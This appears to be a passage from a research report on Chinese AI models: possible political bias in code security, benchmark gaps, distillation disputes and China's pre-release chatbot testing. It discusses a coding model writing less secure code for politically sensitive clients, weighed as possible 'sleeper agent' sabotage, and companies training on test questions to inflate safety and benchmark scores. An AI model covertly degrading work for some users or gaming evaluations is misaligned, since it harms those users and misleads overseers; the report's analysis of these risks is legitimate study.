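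CrowdStrike also tested a smaller model that DeepSeek made by training Meta's Llama on R1's answers. This model showed the same biases, often more strongly. No Chinese company chose Llama's original training text, so the result suggests a model can pick up the biases from R1's answers alone. Running the same test on the original Llama would show whether it already had them.

Hirundo has found a related effect in small "decision models", which decide what other AI systems may answer or do. Leybovich (2026), in *Perplexity and Cloudflare Decision Models Carry China Bias*, reports results on a 100-point scale of how much a request should be restricted. A Qwen-based model from the American company Perplexity scored requests about China 16 points higher than matched requests about other places. The difference was about zero for a comparable OpenAI model. This shows political caution spreading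 to a new task, but the requests still concerned China, so it is weaker evidence of harm to unrelated work than insecure code would be. Hirundo's patches cut the bias by 46 to 82 percent without lowering any model's accuracy on a public benchmark by more than a point.

Deliberate sabotage would fit the pattern of which clients received less secure code. Luria uses the term "sleeper agent" for a model that behaves normally until a trigger appears, although Hirundo admits that its study can't tell whether anyone created the gap on purpose. As sabotage, it would have been rather ineffective, because Qwen3-Coder left 59 percent of the Chinese contractor's apps open to attack, compared with 70 percent of the American contractor's, through a common mistake that any attacker could exploit. A saboteur might still prefer a small increase in common mistakes because it is easier to deny than a backdoor.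 But Booz Allen examined some 460,000 lines of code and found no backdoors.

The most mundane explanation is that models react to many irrelevant words. *The Language of Security* (2026) cites evidence that small changes in wording can significantly reduce the correctness of generated code, and tests whether removing a single part of a sentence also affects the code's security. A model might write longer programs for a defence contractor than for a football club, which would give attackers more code to exploit. The model might also have learned from real code that small campaign groups have less secure websites than banks.

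Country names influence American models too. In *Geopolitical alignment* (2026), GPT-5 gave policies an average score of 82 out of 100 when the United States endorsed them and 70 when China did. Claude Sonnet's averages were 72 and 54. Scoring a policy is very different from writing a login page, but these models had no training in Chinese political rules, so a change in output when a different country is named isn't enough to show that such rules are the cause.

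The client's name probably has some effect on Qwen3-Coder, since two companies found one using different methods. Sabotage is the least likely cause. It is much harder to tell whether the cause is a learned political association or ordinary sensitivity, because nobody has published a comparison that would distinguish them.

### An experiment that would separate the explanations

Researchers could start with an open-weight model from outside China, such as OpenAI's GPT-OSS, and make three copies. They would train the first to follow Chinese political rules, including rules about Tibet and Falun Gong. They would train the second on the same number of examples, with the same kinds of refusal and criticism, but about an invented region. The third would get no extra training. All three would write the same programs for clients in Tibet, in the invented region and in several ordinary places, and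 the researchers would attack the finished apps as Hirundo did.

If political training creates harmful associations, the first copy should write worse code for Tibetan clients and the second for clients in the invented region, while the third should do neither. If models are instead sensitive to unusual clients in general, all three copies should show about the same gaps in code quality. The invented region is useful because its name has no history that could explain the result.

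Detecting an 8-point difference between two copies' gaps would take about 800 programs for each client and copy. For eight clients and three copies, the total would be about 19,200 programs, fewer than CrowdStrike collected from R1 alone.

The experiment could not prove sabotage. If none of the copies developed a gap like Qwen3-Coder's, something else in Alibaba's training would have to have caused it, and only the company's training data or testimony from its staff could show whether anyone intended the gap.

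### Whether the developer would notice

A developer can check code without relying on anyone's honest opinion, so this fault should be easier to find than a false account of history, but the usual tools may still miss it. Hirundo ran a common scanner, which reads code without executing it, on 1,840 of the apps. With the rules Hirundo used, the scanner flagged two apps, while BaxBench's attacks succeeded against 1,144.

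Someone also has to think of testing the model with requests for politically sensitive clients. An engineer at Alibaba might hesitate to write hundreds of prompts requesting code for Falun Gong and record which ones got bad code. A Uyghur group whose website leaked its members' names would be unlikely to complain to the company. The engineers could then have excellent test results for ordinary clients and never learn that code for sensitive clients was worse. This is a guess about how the company works, but it is the most plausible way for political fear to hide a fault in code, which is easy to check.

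## Strong Chinese models in mathematics and coding

Chinese models are good at mathematics and at coding tasks that have nothing to do with politics, although their makers work under some of the strictest censorship in the world. Most requests for code are nonpolitical, and few people ask a chatbot to write software for a group that Beijing dislikes. Their strength in these fields is the main evidence against the claim that censorship makes models less capable.

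### How far behind the best Chinese models are

The testing firm Artificial Analysis combines nine tests into an Intelligence Index. According to *中国模型全部跌出前10，中美的AI差距又拉大了？* (2026), an article on the Chinese business news site Huxiu, American companies held the top ten places in the index on 8 December 2026. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 led with 65 points. The best Chinese model, MiniMax M4, came twelfth with 47.

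The gap varies a lot by subject. Most of the scores below are from October and come from Artificial Analysis (2026). MiniMax M4's are from December and come from IT之家's *MiniMax M4获Artificial Analysis 47分，下一代M4.1已在开发中* (2026). The school mathematics scores are from July and come from *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026), by the American government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Z.ai is the new name of Zhipu AI.

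| Task | Best Chinese score | Best American score |
|---|---|---|
| School competition mathematics, three tests | GLM-5.2, 96 to 99% | GPT-5.5, 96 to 100% |
| Command-line tasks (Terminal-Bench 4.0) | Kimi K3.1 Pro, 67% | below 67% |
| Changes to real software (FrontierCode 2.0) | MiniMax M4, 33% | Claude Opus 5.5, 46% |
| Scientific research tasks (Terminal-Bench-Science) | MiniMax M4, 43% | GPT-6 Astra, 63% |
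| Research-level physics (CritPt v2) | Kimi K3.1 Pro, 45% | GPT-6 Astra, 72% |
| Expert questions (HLE-Diamond) | Kimi K3.1 Pro, 37% | Claude Opus 5.5, 68% |

In October a Chinese model had the highest score on one of the two coding tests. The best Chinese model trails by 13 points on the other, which counts a change as correct only if the software's maintainers would accept it. The real gap is probably a little larger, because the American companies have released stronger models since October.

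The school mathematics tests are too easy to separate the leading models. CAISI (2026) tested DeepSeek V4 Pro in April, and the model solved 96 percent of the 58 problems on a test drawn from a Stanford competition. GPT-5.5 solved 99 percent, a difference of about two problems. On a private test of rewriting programs in another programming language, DeepSeek scored 44 percent and GPT-5.5 scored 78 percent.

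CAISI also combined its tests into a single rating. It assumed that

chance of solving a task = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ))

where θ is the model's ability and δ is the difficulty of the task. It then rescaled the abilities so that 400 extra points multiply the odds of success by ten. GPT-5.5's rating was 1260 and DeepSeek's was 800, so GPT-5.5's odds on any given task are about 14 times as high. If GPT-5.5 solves a task 80 percent of the time, DeepSeek should solve it about 22 percent of the time.

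The gap is also wide on long tasks that a model carries out by itself. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (July 2026) describes a 32-step attack on a simulated company network. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, while the best American models reached step 28.5. In another test, on 41 software flaws, Kimi never took full control of the target, while the leading American models did so 20 times on average. The testers switched off some of the American models' safeguards, so the public versions might have done worse.

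Estimates of how far Chinese models lag range from three months to more than a year. CAISI put DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind. Epoch AI, a research group, finds that Chinese models have trailed by an average of seven months since 2023, though the gap has varied from four to fourteen months. EconoTimes' *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level* (2026) gives the shortest lag, 93 days, but that figure covers only one model on one index.

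### Public and private tests

For most of 2026, China seemed to have almost caught up with the United States. Caixin Global (2026) reported in April that Stanford University's AI Index put the gap between the best American and Chinese models at 2.7 percent. Bloomberg Intelligence put it at 6 percent in June, according to ChinaTechNews' *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026). In early October, *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), an article in the state-run newspaper China Daily, put it at around 3 percent.

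Later that month Artificial Analysis replaced much of its index. Sixty percent of the new version is tests with private questions or hidden answers, which companies can't easily train for. The gap between the leader and the best open-weight model, which was Chinese, grew from 3 points to 12. VnExpress' *Mô hình AI mở của Trung Quốc có thể kém hơn* (2026) quotes Sridhar Ramaswamy, who runs the data company Snowflake, asking whether open models had really been catching up or whether the old tests had leaked. Nathan Lambert, who is sympathetic to open models, thought the old ranking had overrated them.

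DeepSeek's own results differ from CAISI's in a similar way. V4 Pro was level with American models about two months old on the tests DeepSeek chose to report, but with one about eight months old on CAISI's tests. CAISI works for a rival government, but it committed to its set of tests in advance and reproduced one of DeepSeek's own scores to check that it was running the model properly.

Leaked questions can't explain the whole change, because the new index also gives more weight to long agent tasks. DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash scored 28 percent on the private FrontierCode test, ahead of Google's Gemini 4 Argon at 25.7 percent (杨, 2026, *Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index v5 基准上线*). A company that had only memorised public tests wouldn't beat Google on a private one. The gap between the best American and Chinese scores on the same index then grew from 12 to 18 points in about six weeks, as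 the American score rose by 7 points and the Chinese score by 1.

If Chinese companies did train for public tests more than American ones, their published scores would be less reliable, which is one of the supposed effects of censorship. But the motive would probably be commercial, since high scores attract customers and investors, and the Chinese government doesn't punish engineers for reporting low math scores.

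### Foreign text and computer code

Chinese developers can avoid some effects of domestic censorship by training on text from outside China. Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages that many developers use, is 43.2 percent English and 5.2 percent Chinese, according to Hot Air's *Vanishing Archives, Faltering Algorithms*.

Chinese companies rarely publish how much of their training data is in each language, but DeepSeek did so for some early models. *DeepSeek-Coder* (2024) describes a corpus that was 87 percent computer code, 10 percent English text about code and 3 percent Chinese text. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) describes further training of a coding model on data that was 56 percent web pages about mathematics and 20 percent code. DeepSeek's general models use far more Chinese. The corpus for *DeepSeek-V2* (2024) contained about 12 percent more Chinese than English.

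Very little of this text repeats the state's wording. Waight and colleagues found such wording in 1.64 percent of Chinese web documents. At that rate, it would make up about 0.05 percent of DeepSeek-Coder's corpus, and under 1 percent of DeepSeek-V2's even if that corpus contained only Chinese and English. Shares this small are reassuring about a model's mathematics, but not about its answers on political subjects such as Xi Jinping.

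### Answers that a program can check

Reinforcement learning on checkable tasks also needs no honest human reporter. *DeepSeekMath* introduced a version of this method that many companies now use. The model tries the same problem several times, and a program gives each attempt a reward r, for example 1 if the final answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. The training then uses

(r − average reward) / standard deviation of the rewards

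to decide how strongly to encourage or discourage each attempt. Suppose two attempts out of eight are right. The average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each right attempt scores +1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. The model becomes more likely to reason as it did in the two successful attempts, and no rater has expressed an opinion.

In its January 2025 paper on R1, DeepSeek reported that training of this kind raised an experimental model's score on an American mathematics competition from 15.6 to 71.0 percent, without any human examples of how to reason. Companies have since put more computing power into reinforcement learning. The Chinese blogger 有机大橘子 (2026) writes in *测了两天，简单来说一说MiniMax M4吧* that MiniMax used a fifth as much computing power for M4's reinforcement learning as for its pretraining, and plans to raise this to half. Some of that training will involve tasks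 that no program can check, but the trend makes developers less dependent on human text and human ratings.

An automatic check covers only what someone wrote it to cover, so a program can pass every test and still be insecure, as in the apps that Qwen3-Coder wrote for politically sensitive clients. A checker also needs a correct answer to compare with, which is easy to get for a sum. But for questions about Chinese history, the state decides which answer counts as correct.

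### Learning from American models

Distillation can give a Chinese developer knowledge that American companies gathered from their own data and users. In January 2025 OpenAI said it had seen evidence that DeepSeek was training on outputs from OpenAI's models. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. It attributed more than 13 million of these exchanges to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot and 150,000 to DeepSeek.

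DeepSeek answered the earlier charge in September 2025, when *Nature* published its R1 paper. It said its base model had learned from ordinary web pages, some containing answers generated by OpenAI's models, but that it had not deliberately distilled those models. In February 2026, the three companies did not immediately reply to reporters' questions about Anthropic's accusation.

Anthropic competes with these companies and has campaigned for tighter controls on chip exports to China, so it has an interest in making their success look like it came from others' work. Outsiders can't check its account logs, and the number of exchanges doesn't show how much they helped. If each exchange contained 1,000 tokens, MiniMax's would total 13 billion. That is far less than the 32 trillion tokens in DeepSeek-V4's corpus, but it would be a lot for post-training, where a few thousand good examples can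 change how a model works.

Anthropic also said that DeepSeek had asked Claude for "censorship-safe" ways to answer questions about dissidents and party leaders, probably to train its own models to steer away from those subjects. If so, DeepSeek developed its censorship partly by using an American model that could discuss those subjects openly.

Distillation makes the strength of Chinese models harder to interpret, because a model that learned from Claude is weaker evidence that Chinese data are good enough on their own. American companies can also try to block distillation, and Huxiu lists barriers against it among the reasons for the growing gap. The Decoder suggested that distillation might explain why Kimi K3 did so badly at attacking software. American models refuse many requests for help with such attacks, so a developer who copied their answers would have few examples to learn from.

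### Subjects that remain exposed

These protections are weaker in subjects such as Chinese history, where foreign text covers famous events like Tiananmen but not obscure ones like the protest in Pantu.

Chinese law is a harder case because most of the relevant text exists only in China. Hot Air's article reports that Chinese courts posted 23 million rulings in a public database in 2020, but only 3 million in 2023. American companies can't access the missing rulings either, so a Chinese developer can't recover them by distilling an American model. The courts probably don't omit rulings at random. Suppose citizens bring 1,000 lawsuits against local governments and win 200, and the courts publish every loss but only 50 of the wins. A model trained on the published rulings would estimate a citizen's chance of winning at about 6 percent instead of 20 percent.

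Censorship may handicap private developers more than the state. In late 2023 the Supreme People's Court told courts to put their rulings into an internal database for court staff. A company that builds software for judges might therefore get the full record while one that advises people who want to sue does not.

In social science, a model that predicts Chinese public opinion has to learn from surveys and posts by people who may be hiding their views, and later events may never reveal that they were. Forecasts are easier to check because they can be compared with what happens, but only if someone measures the outcome honestly. Market prices soon show whether an exchange rate forecast was right, but a forecast of provincial growth may be judged against another inflated report.

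The Intelligence Index covers office work, coding, science and general questions. A high or low score is weak evidence of whether a model understands Chinese courts or voters, so Chinese models' success on such tests can't rule out harm from censorship in those subjects.

### Other causes of the gap

Censorship is a poor explanation for most of the remaining gap. Some of the widest gaps in the table are in physics and scientific computing, where censors have little interest. If censorship were the main cause, Chinese models should trail most in subjects that touch on politics.

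The gap also changes too quickly for censorship to explain it. MiniMax's M4 scored 47 on the index, up from 19 for its previous model, M3, although the company built both under much the same rules. In July, Artificial Analysis counted six companies with models above 50 on the old index. Four were American and two, Moonshot and Z.ai, were Chinese. None came from Europe, Japan or India, where developers don't face Chinese censorship, so building a leading model takes much more than free speech.

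Chips are the most obvious alternative explanation. The United States restricts exports of the best chips to China. Huxiu cites an estimate that OpenAI has computing power equal to 1.8 million of Nvidia's B300 chips, at least 36 times as much as DeepSeek. MiniMax titled its announcement of M4 *The Intelligence Frontier Under Compute Constraints*. 有机大橘子 thinks people exaggerate the problem, and cites Anthropic's statement that it trained most of this year's Claude models with less than 10²⁶ operations each. But a company also needs chips for failed experiments and for serving customers.

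American companies also have more money. The Stanford report put private investment in AI in the United States at $285.9 billion. American companies may also be pulling ahead by using their own models for research. Huxiu reports that the share of Anthropic's research led by Claude has risen from under 1 percent to 26 percent. A small lead can grow if better models speed up the development of their successors.

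A shortage of able researchers is a less convincing explanation, since China produced 41 percent of top AI papers, according to the same Stanford report. Censorship might still lead good engineers to work abroad, but people also move for pay, access to chips and interesting colleagues.

Wang Lingyi, a Chinese technology writer, argued in June that American companies benefit from watching customers around the world do real work with their products, because they can use failed tasks for training. Of the causes discussed here, this one is closest to the dictator's dilemma because it concerns feedback. But Wang attributes Chinese companies' shortage of feedback to weaker products and fewer foreign customers, and doesn't suggest that Chinese users are afraid to complain about a broken program.

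In February 2025, in the closest thing to a direct test, the American company Perplexity retrained DeepSeek-R1 to answer questions on about 300 subjects that China censors. Perplexity reported that the model's scores in mathematics and reasoning hardly changed. As with Hirundo's repaired Qwen model, this suggests that the political training wasn't limiting the model's technical ability. The retraining didn't test whether R1 would have been better if its developers had pretrained it on uncensored text.

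### Blocked search engines

Censorship can also harm technical work by cutting researchers off from foreign tools. In 2014 the Chinese government blocked Google and its services, including Google Scholar, a search engine for academic papers. *Shadow of the Great Firewall* (Zheng and Wang, 2020) compared patents by inventors in China with those by inventors in nearby places that still had access. After the block, the Chinese inventors drew on a narrower range of ideas and stayed closer to fields they already knew.

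The effect was stronger in fields close to science and weaker for inventors with many collaborators, who could presumably ask a colleague instead. This pattern is more likely if the loss of the search engine caused the effect than if Chinese research was in a general downturn. Kong, Lin and colleagues (2022), in *Information Accessibility and Corporate Innovation*, studied Google's earlier withdrawal from mainland China in 2010 and also found that it reduced innovation.

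These studies are the best evidence that Chinese censorship has harmed work with no political content. Losing Google could matter to a chemist who never used it to search for anything political. But the studies measure patents across the economy, and a leading AI company is probably much better protected than the average inventor. It can pay for an approved international connection, hire people who studied abroad and download published papers in bulk. Chinese AI researchers clearly know what their American colleagues publish. The harm may fall more on students and small firms, and no one has measured how many good AI researchers China lacks because of censorship.

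### State surveillance data

An authoritarian state can also give developers data that they couldn't get elsewhere. In *Data-intensive Innovation and the State*, Beraja, Yang and Yuchtman (2023) studied Chinese facial-recognition firms that sold software to the police in the 2010s. Such a contract gives a firm money and prestige as well as data, so the paper isolates the effect of the data by comparing contracts with police departments that had many surveillance cameras to contracts with departments that had few.

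Firms whose contracts came with more video later produced significantly more software for commercial customers. A program that learns to recognise faces in police video can also recognise customers in a shop. In the *AI-tocracy* study, purchases also followed local unrest, so repression supplied developers in this industry with both customers and training data.

The advantage doesn't carry over to most language models. Police video won't help a chatbot prove theorems, and a state's records of private messages would be more useful for training a model to imitate conversation than to write software. Most of the text used to train models to code is already public.

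### The "stability tax" and adoption abroad

An August 2026 article in *East Asia Forum*, summarised in IANS's *Chinese AI models lack credible data due to censorship* (2026), argues that Beijing's insistence on political control imposes a "stability tax" on Chinese AI. It contrasts language models, which are valuable because they can discuss anything, with batteries and electric cars, where China can lead because users don't need to talk to the product. The article accepts that DeepSeek-R1 did very well in mathematics and coding. Its evidence of harm comes from political questions and customers' distrust, so the tax it describes is mostly lost sales.

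Estimated downloads of DeepSeek's app fell from 171 million in 2025 to 35 million in the first half of 2026. At that rate, the 2026 total would be almost 60 percent lower than the 2025 total. Most large companies outside China buy AI from American providers, and Australia, Taiwan and Italy have barred DeepSeek from government systems. Censorship is only one possible reason. The 2025 figure includes downloads driven by excitement after R1's release, rivals have improved since, and the governments were largely worried about security and privacy.

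ChinaFile's *Censorship Is Not Deterring Global Adoption of Chinese AI* (2026) comes to nearly the opposite conclusion. According to the article, when Baidu launched Ernie Bot in 2023 with only recorded demonstrations, many observers thought censorship would keep Chinese chatbots from competing. DeepSeek and others have since built models that compete internationally. A Hugging Face report cited there found that Chinese open models made up about 41 percent of downloads over the past year.

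Both can be right because they describe different customers. A programmer who downloads a free model to sort invoices may never see it refuse a question. A bank that wants a chatbot for the public has to worry about what it will say about Taiwan. Download counts also overstate use. OpenRouter is a service that gives programmers access to many companies' models. Dax Raad, a software entrepreneur, estimated that a single cabinet of Nvidia servers could have handled almost all of one day's DeepSeek traffic on OpenRouter, according to VnExpress. OpenRouter is only part of the market, but this was little traffic for such a famous model.

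These customers also care about price, where the Chinese advantage is shrinking. Huxiu reports that GLM-5.4 scores 42 on the index at $5.08 per task, while OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Sol scores 57 at $1.01. MiniMax M4 is cheaper than GLM at $1.74, but it still costs more than Sol and scores lower. A Chinese company could therefore lose foreign customers over price and performance, even if none of them considered censorship.

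A developer that loses foreign customers also loses the feedback that Wang considers so valuable. Open-weight models recover little of that feedback, because a company that runs a downloaded model on its own servers doesn't have to report the model's failures to the developer.

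## Government tests before a chatbot's release

Chinese developers also get feedback from their government, which tests chatbots before the public can use them. An outside examiner could catch faults that a company's staff miss or prefer not to mention. But if companies learn to pass the tests without fixing those faults, the government will believe their chatbots are safer than they are.

### From a finished model to a filing

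The Chinese central government's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023), in force since August 2023, require a company to assess its service and file it with the authorities if the service could influence public opinion or mobilise people, as almost any public chatbot could. In *Cybersecurity 2026*, the lawyers Yin, Deng and colleagues (2026) explain that the company files its algorithm with the central Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator, and separately files its service with the CAC's provincial office. Models that a company or laboratory never offers to the mainland public are exempt.

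The measures require chatbots to uphold "Core Socialist Values" and companies to improve accuracy, but they set no pass marks. TC260, a national committee on cybersecurity standards, set those in its *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2024). The State Administration for Market Regulation's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), a national standard that took effect in November 2025, succeeded that document and kept the same main thresholds. Some of the companies that take the test helped draft the 2025 standard, including Baidu, Alibaba, Huawei, DeepSeek and MiniMax.

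Both documents list 31 risks in five groups.

| Group | Risks | Examples | Minimum test questions per risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violations of socialist core values | 8 | Subversion, separatism, harm to the national image, terrorism, obscenity | 50 |
| Discrimination | 9 | By ethnicity, gender, age or health | 50 |
| Commercial violations | 5 | Copyright infringement, leaked trade secrets | 20 |
| Violations of other people's rights | 7 | Harm to someone's health, defamation, loss of privacy | 20 |
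| Failures in sensitive services | 2 | Wrong or useless answers in medicine or counselling | 20 |

### Rules for the training text

The checks begin with the training data, before the chatbot is built. A developer must take a random sample from each source, and if more than 5 percent of the sample is "illegal and unhealthy", it may not collect anything from that source. It samples again after collecting the data. "Illegal and unhealthy" mainly covers the first four groups in the table, so both a dissident's blog and a site full of pirated textbooks could fail.

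This rule could remove training data on subjects that censors don't care about. Suppose 600 of a foreign news site's 10,000 pages contain forbidden political content. The developer loses all 10,000, including any on science and sport, whereas filtering page by page would remove only 600. But the standard also lets a developer treat an open dataset as one source. A large web crawl that includes the same news site might contain less than 5 percent forbidden content overall, and the developer would then only have to filter out the offending pages.

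The final check on the data is fairly loose. Assessors read at least 4,000 items, and 96 percent must be free of the listed risks. They also run software over at least a tenth of the data, and 98 percent of that sample must pass. Two percent of DeepSeek-V4's 32-trillion-token corpus would be 640 billion tokens. A corpus could therefore meet the standard and still contain a great deal about Tiananmen, which would help explain why Chinese models seem to store facts that don't appear in their answers.

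The 2024 document also banned training on any information that China blocks under its internet laws. Taken literally, this would have ruled out Wikipedia. The 2025 standard has no such clause. Under both documents, developers who use foreign data should combine it "reasonably" with domestic data, but neither sets a ratio, so a developer can probably still rely heavily on foreign text.

Companies must also give human raters separate written instructions for labelling that improves a model's abilities and labelling that makes it safer. This could keep political caution from affecting the ratings of ordinary answers, if raters don't apply the same caution to both.

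### The questions and the pass marks

To test the finished model, the developer must prepare at least 2,000 questions on the 31 risks, at least 500 questions that the model should refuse, and at least 500 harmless questions that it should answer. The developer must update the questions at least once a month.

| Questions | Minimum sample | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|
| On the 31 risks | 1,000 checked by people and 1,000 by software | At least 90% of answers contain none of the risks |
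| To be refused | 300 | At least 95% refused |
| Harmless | 300 | At most 5% refused |

The 90 percent pass mark applies to the whole sample, not to each risk separately. Suppose a company has 2,000 questions, including 20 about endangering someone's health. A random sample of 1,000 will contain about ten of these. A chatbot that gives dangerous health advice in response to all ten but passes every other question would still score 99 percent.

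The tests limit how often a chatbot can refuse harmless questions. Without this limit, a chatbot could pass by refusing everything. The *Financial Times*, quoted in Language Log's *Government dampers on AI in the PRC, part 2*, reported the limit, citing staff at groups that help companies through the tests. The limit suggests that the government noticed one drawback of censorship and tried to contain it.

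The harmless questions must cover subjects such as China's political system and history, but CEIAS points out that the companies probably write the questions themselves. A question about the year the People's Republic was founded would count as history. A model that often refuses sensitive questions, as DeepSeek does, could still meet the 5 percent limit if all its harmless questions were that easy.

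A chatbot can also evade a question without refusing it. When CEIAS asked Moonshot's Kimi about sensitive topics in other countries, Kimi ignored the country it was asked about and repeated official Chinese positions in about a third of its answers. Such answers might not count toward the standard's limit on refusals. However, CEIAS accessed Kimi through OpenRouter, where some suppliers may have changed how the model behaves.

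### How the regulator checks

A company can assess its own model or hire another firm to do it. Under the 2024 document, a company that did its own assessment needed the signatures of its legal representative and the managers responsible for safety and legal matters. If nobody else checked, these people would have the same reason to exaggerate as a governor who reports his own province's growth.

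The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) sent auditors to ByteDance, Alibaba, Moonshot and 01.AI, according to The Asia Business Daily's *What Are President Xi Jinping's Achievements?*, which cites the *Financial Times*. The auditors reviewed training data and safety procedures, and examined the models' answers about sensitive politics and Xi Jinping. An employee of a company in Hangzhou said that a team from the regulator visited its office and that the company took several months to pass.

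Companies may learn little from these tests. Euronews (2024) relays the account of a firm that failed the first round for unclear reasons and passed after "guessing and adjusting". Suppose the firm made five changes and only one was necessary. It couldn't tell which one, and undoing any of them might make it fail again, so it would probably keep all five even if the others only made the chatbot more evasive. A list of the failed answers would have prevented this.

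Companies can't easily get the rules clarified in court either. In a report by Calvet-Bademunt, Mchangama and colleagues (2025), the legal scholar Ge Chen writes that the authorities interpret vague terms such as "public order" broadly, and that no Chinese court has ever weighed free speech against another interest.

The regulator also seems to ask for much more than the written minimum. The *Wall Street Journal*, quoted in Language Log's *Government dampers on AI in the PRC*, reported in July 2024 that companies had to prepare 20,000 to 70,000 test questions. They also had to submit 5,000 to 10,000 questions that the model would refuse to answer, about half of them political.

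### Registrations and enforcement

The number of approved services has grown quickly. The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) counted 64 by December 2023 and 302 a year later (Cui, 2025). The total reached 748 by the end of 2025 (MLex, *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025*, 2026) and 1,245 by the end of October 2026 (CAC, *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）*, 2026). Another 955 applications use a model that has already been filed and need only a local registration.

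Local officials may have their own reasons to want a high number of filings. GMT8 Press' *The average duration of filing has been reduced to 2 months* (2026) describes a press conference at which Beijing's city government announced that it had helped 216 models through the filing process, more than any other place in China. Its staff give companies individual guidance, which should reduce guesswork, but officials who take pride in the number of filings also have some reason to help a weak model pass. There is no public evidence that this has happened.

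The CAC also pursues services that skip the process. In April 2025 it began a campaign against the misuse of AI. By 20 June it had dealt with more than 3,500 AI products, removed over 960,000 items of content and closed about 3,700 accounts, according to Xinhua's *China has dealt with over 3,500 non-compliant AI products since April* (2025). Much of this had little to do with politics. TechNode's *Shanghai cracks down on illegal AI content on major platforms* (2025) lists tools that undress people in photographs and clone faces or voices without permission, along with unregistered services.

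A second campaign began in April 2026. By July the authorities had dealt with more than 14,000 products, according to Xinhua's *中央网信办深入开展“清朗·整治AI应用乱象”专项行动第一阶段工作* (2026). The increase could reflect more violations, stricter enforcement or the larger number of AI products. The authorities also took down nine open datasets for breaking the rules. The announcement doesn't describe their contents, but if any contained honest text on sensitive subjects, developers who relied on them lost it.

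### Passing without becoming safer

The 2025 standard suggests that developers build a bank of questions that make their model give risky answers, use it to improve the model, and then test the model again. This is a sensible way to find and fix faults, but the standard doesn't tell developers to keep some questions out of training for the final test. A model may do much worse on new questions than on those it was trained on.

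Suppose a chatbot answers 80 percent of risky questions safely. Its developer trains it on all 2,000 questions in the bank until it answers 98 percent of them safely. The chatbot has mostly memorised how to handle these questions, so on new questions about the same risks it improves only from 80 to 82 percent. Its official score now depends on how many of the test questions it has seen.

| Test questions the chatbot trained on | Score | Result |
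|---|---|---|
| All | 98% | Pass |
| Half | 90% | Pass |
| A quarter | 86% | Fail |
| None | 82% | Fail |

Users mostly ask new questions, so for them the chatbot is hardly safer than before. It still passes even if half of the test questions are new. With better training, it might have learned a general rule and reached 95 percent on new questions as well, but a developer that tests only on old questions can't tell whether a chatbot has learned such a rule.

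Questions from the regulator's own auditors are a better test, as long as companies can't predict them. Telecomlive's *How specialised agencies are helping AI companies* summarises a *Wall Street Journal* report on agencies that help companies prepare their chatbots for the tests. An agency with many clients could learn which questions the auditors tend to ask and train the next client's model on them. But it might also teach a company to build a better filter, so the existence of these agencies doesn't prove that companies are cheating.

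Outside researchers could check the official scores by writing 1,000 new questions on the 31 risks and putting them to open-weight Chinese models that have passed the official test. If the models gave acceptable answers to far fewer than 90 percent of the questions, the official scores would probably be too high. The researchers would have to judge answers by the state's criteria, including the political ones, because a stricter standard could also produce low scores.

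### Political questions and other risks

Woo (2025) reported in the *Wall Street Journal* that chatbots worry the government partly because they might lead people to question Party rule. A company therefore has good reason to fix political mistakes first, even if this leaves less time for other faults.

Suppose a chatbot gives acceptable answers to 860 of 1,000 test questions. It fails 60 political questions and 80 on other risks, such as privacy and health. The engineers have time to fix 40 answers before the test. If they divide the work in proportion to the failures, they fix about 17 political answers and 23 others. If they fix only political answers, the score still rises to 900, which is enough to pass, but all 80 other faults remain.

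Nobody has published data on how companies divide their time, but the standard gives more weight to its first group, the eight risks to socialist core values. Each of these needs at least 50 test questions and 200 banned keywords. A risk to someone's health or privacy needs only 20 questions, and the standard sets no minimum number of keywords for it. The questions that a model must refuse have to cover only the first two groups. But the first group includes terrorism and violence, so some of this extra attention goes to dangers that any government would worry about. A filter built for political content may also be easy to adapt to other risks.

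A more worrying problem is that the 2025 standard drops a passage from the 2024 document. That passage told companies to be cautious about AI that might deceive people or copy itself, and to watch for the use of AI in making biological or chemical weapons. None of the 31 risks in the new standard mentions these dangers by name, so a company could get a very high score without learning whether its model has such abilities.

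Some officials also fear that too much regulation would leave China in the second tier, according to Semafor's *Chinese authorities debate how much they should censor AI* (2025). This suggests that criticism of the rules reaches the government, at least when the argument is about national strength.

### What companies and the regulator gain

The tests also give companies information they might not otherwise collect. To file a chatbot in China, even a start-up in a hurry to launch has to write 2,000 questions about discrimination, privacy and copyright, find people to judge the answers, and repeat the assessment after major updates. The standard also requires regular checks for backdoors, a channel for complaints, and staff who monitor the service after launch.

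Some companies have responded with measures unrelated to ideology. According to the CAC's announcement on the 2026 campaign, carried by Xinhua, MiniMax blocked attempts to write viruses and phishing software, Zhipu built a model to review conversations in which a user's intention changes partway through, and DeepSeek added checks for malicious examples planted in its training data. The announcement gives no results, so readers can't tell how well these measures work.

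The regulator may be most useful as an independent check on companies. Under the interim measures, it can make a company explain where its training data came from and how its raters labelled the data. If a chatbot leaks people's addresses, the company might hide the problem to avoid delaying its launch, but the regulator has no obvious reason to do so. Like China's automatic air monitors, the tests can reveal problems that the people responsible might hide.

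The regulator can't independently check a chatbot's accuracy on political subjects, because the state decides which answers are acceptable. A high score on these questions shows only that the chatbot gives acceptable answers, and the government would be wrong to treat the score as evidence of accuracy or general safety.

### Inflated scores in democracies

Companies in democracies also train for tests and choose flattering results. In April 2025 the American company Meta released Llama 4 Maverick and advertised its second place on LMArena, a website where visitors vote for the better of two anonymous answers. Meta had earned this rank with an experimental version tuned for conversation, which differed from the model people could download. Developers noticed within days. The downloadable version came 32nd when LMArena ranked it.

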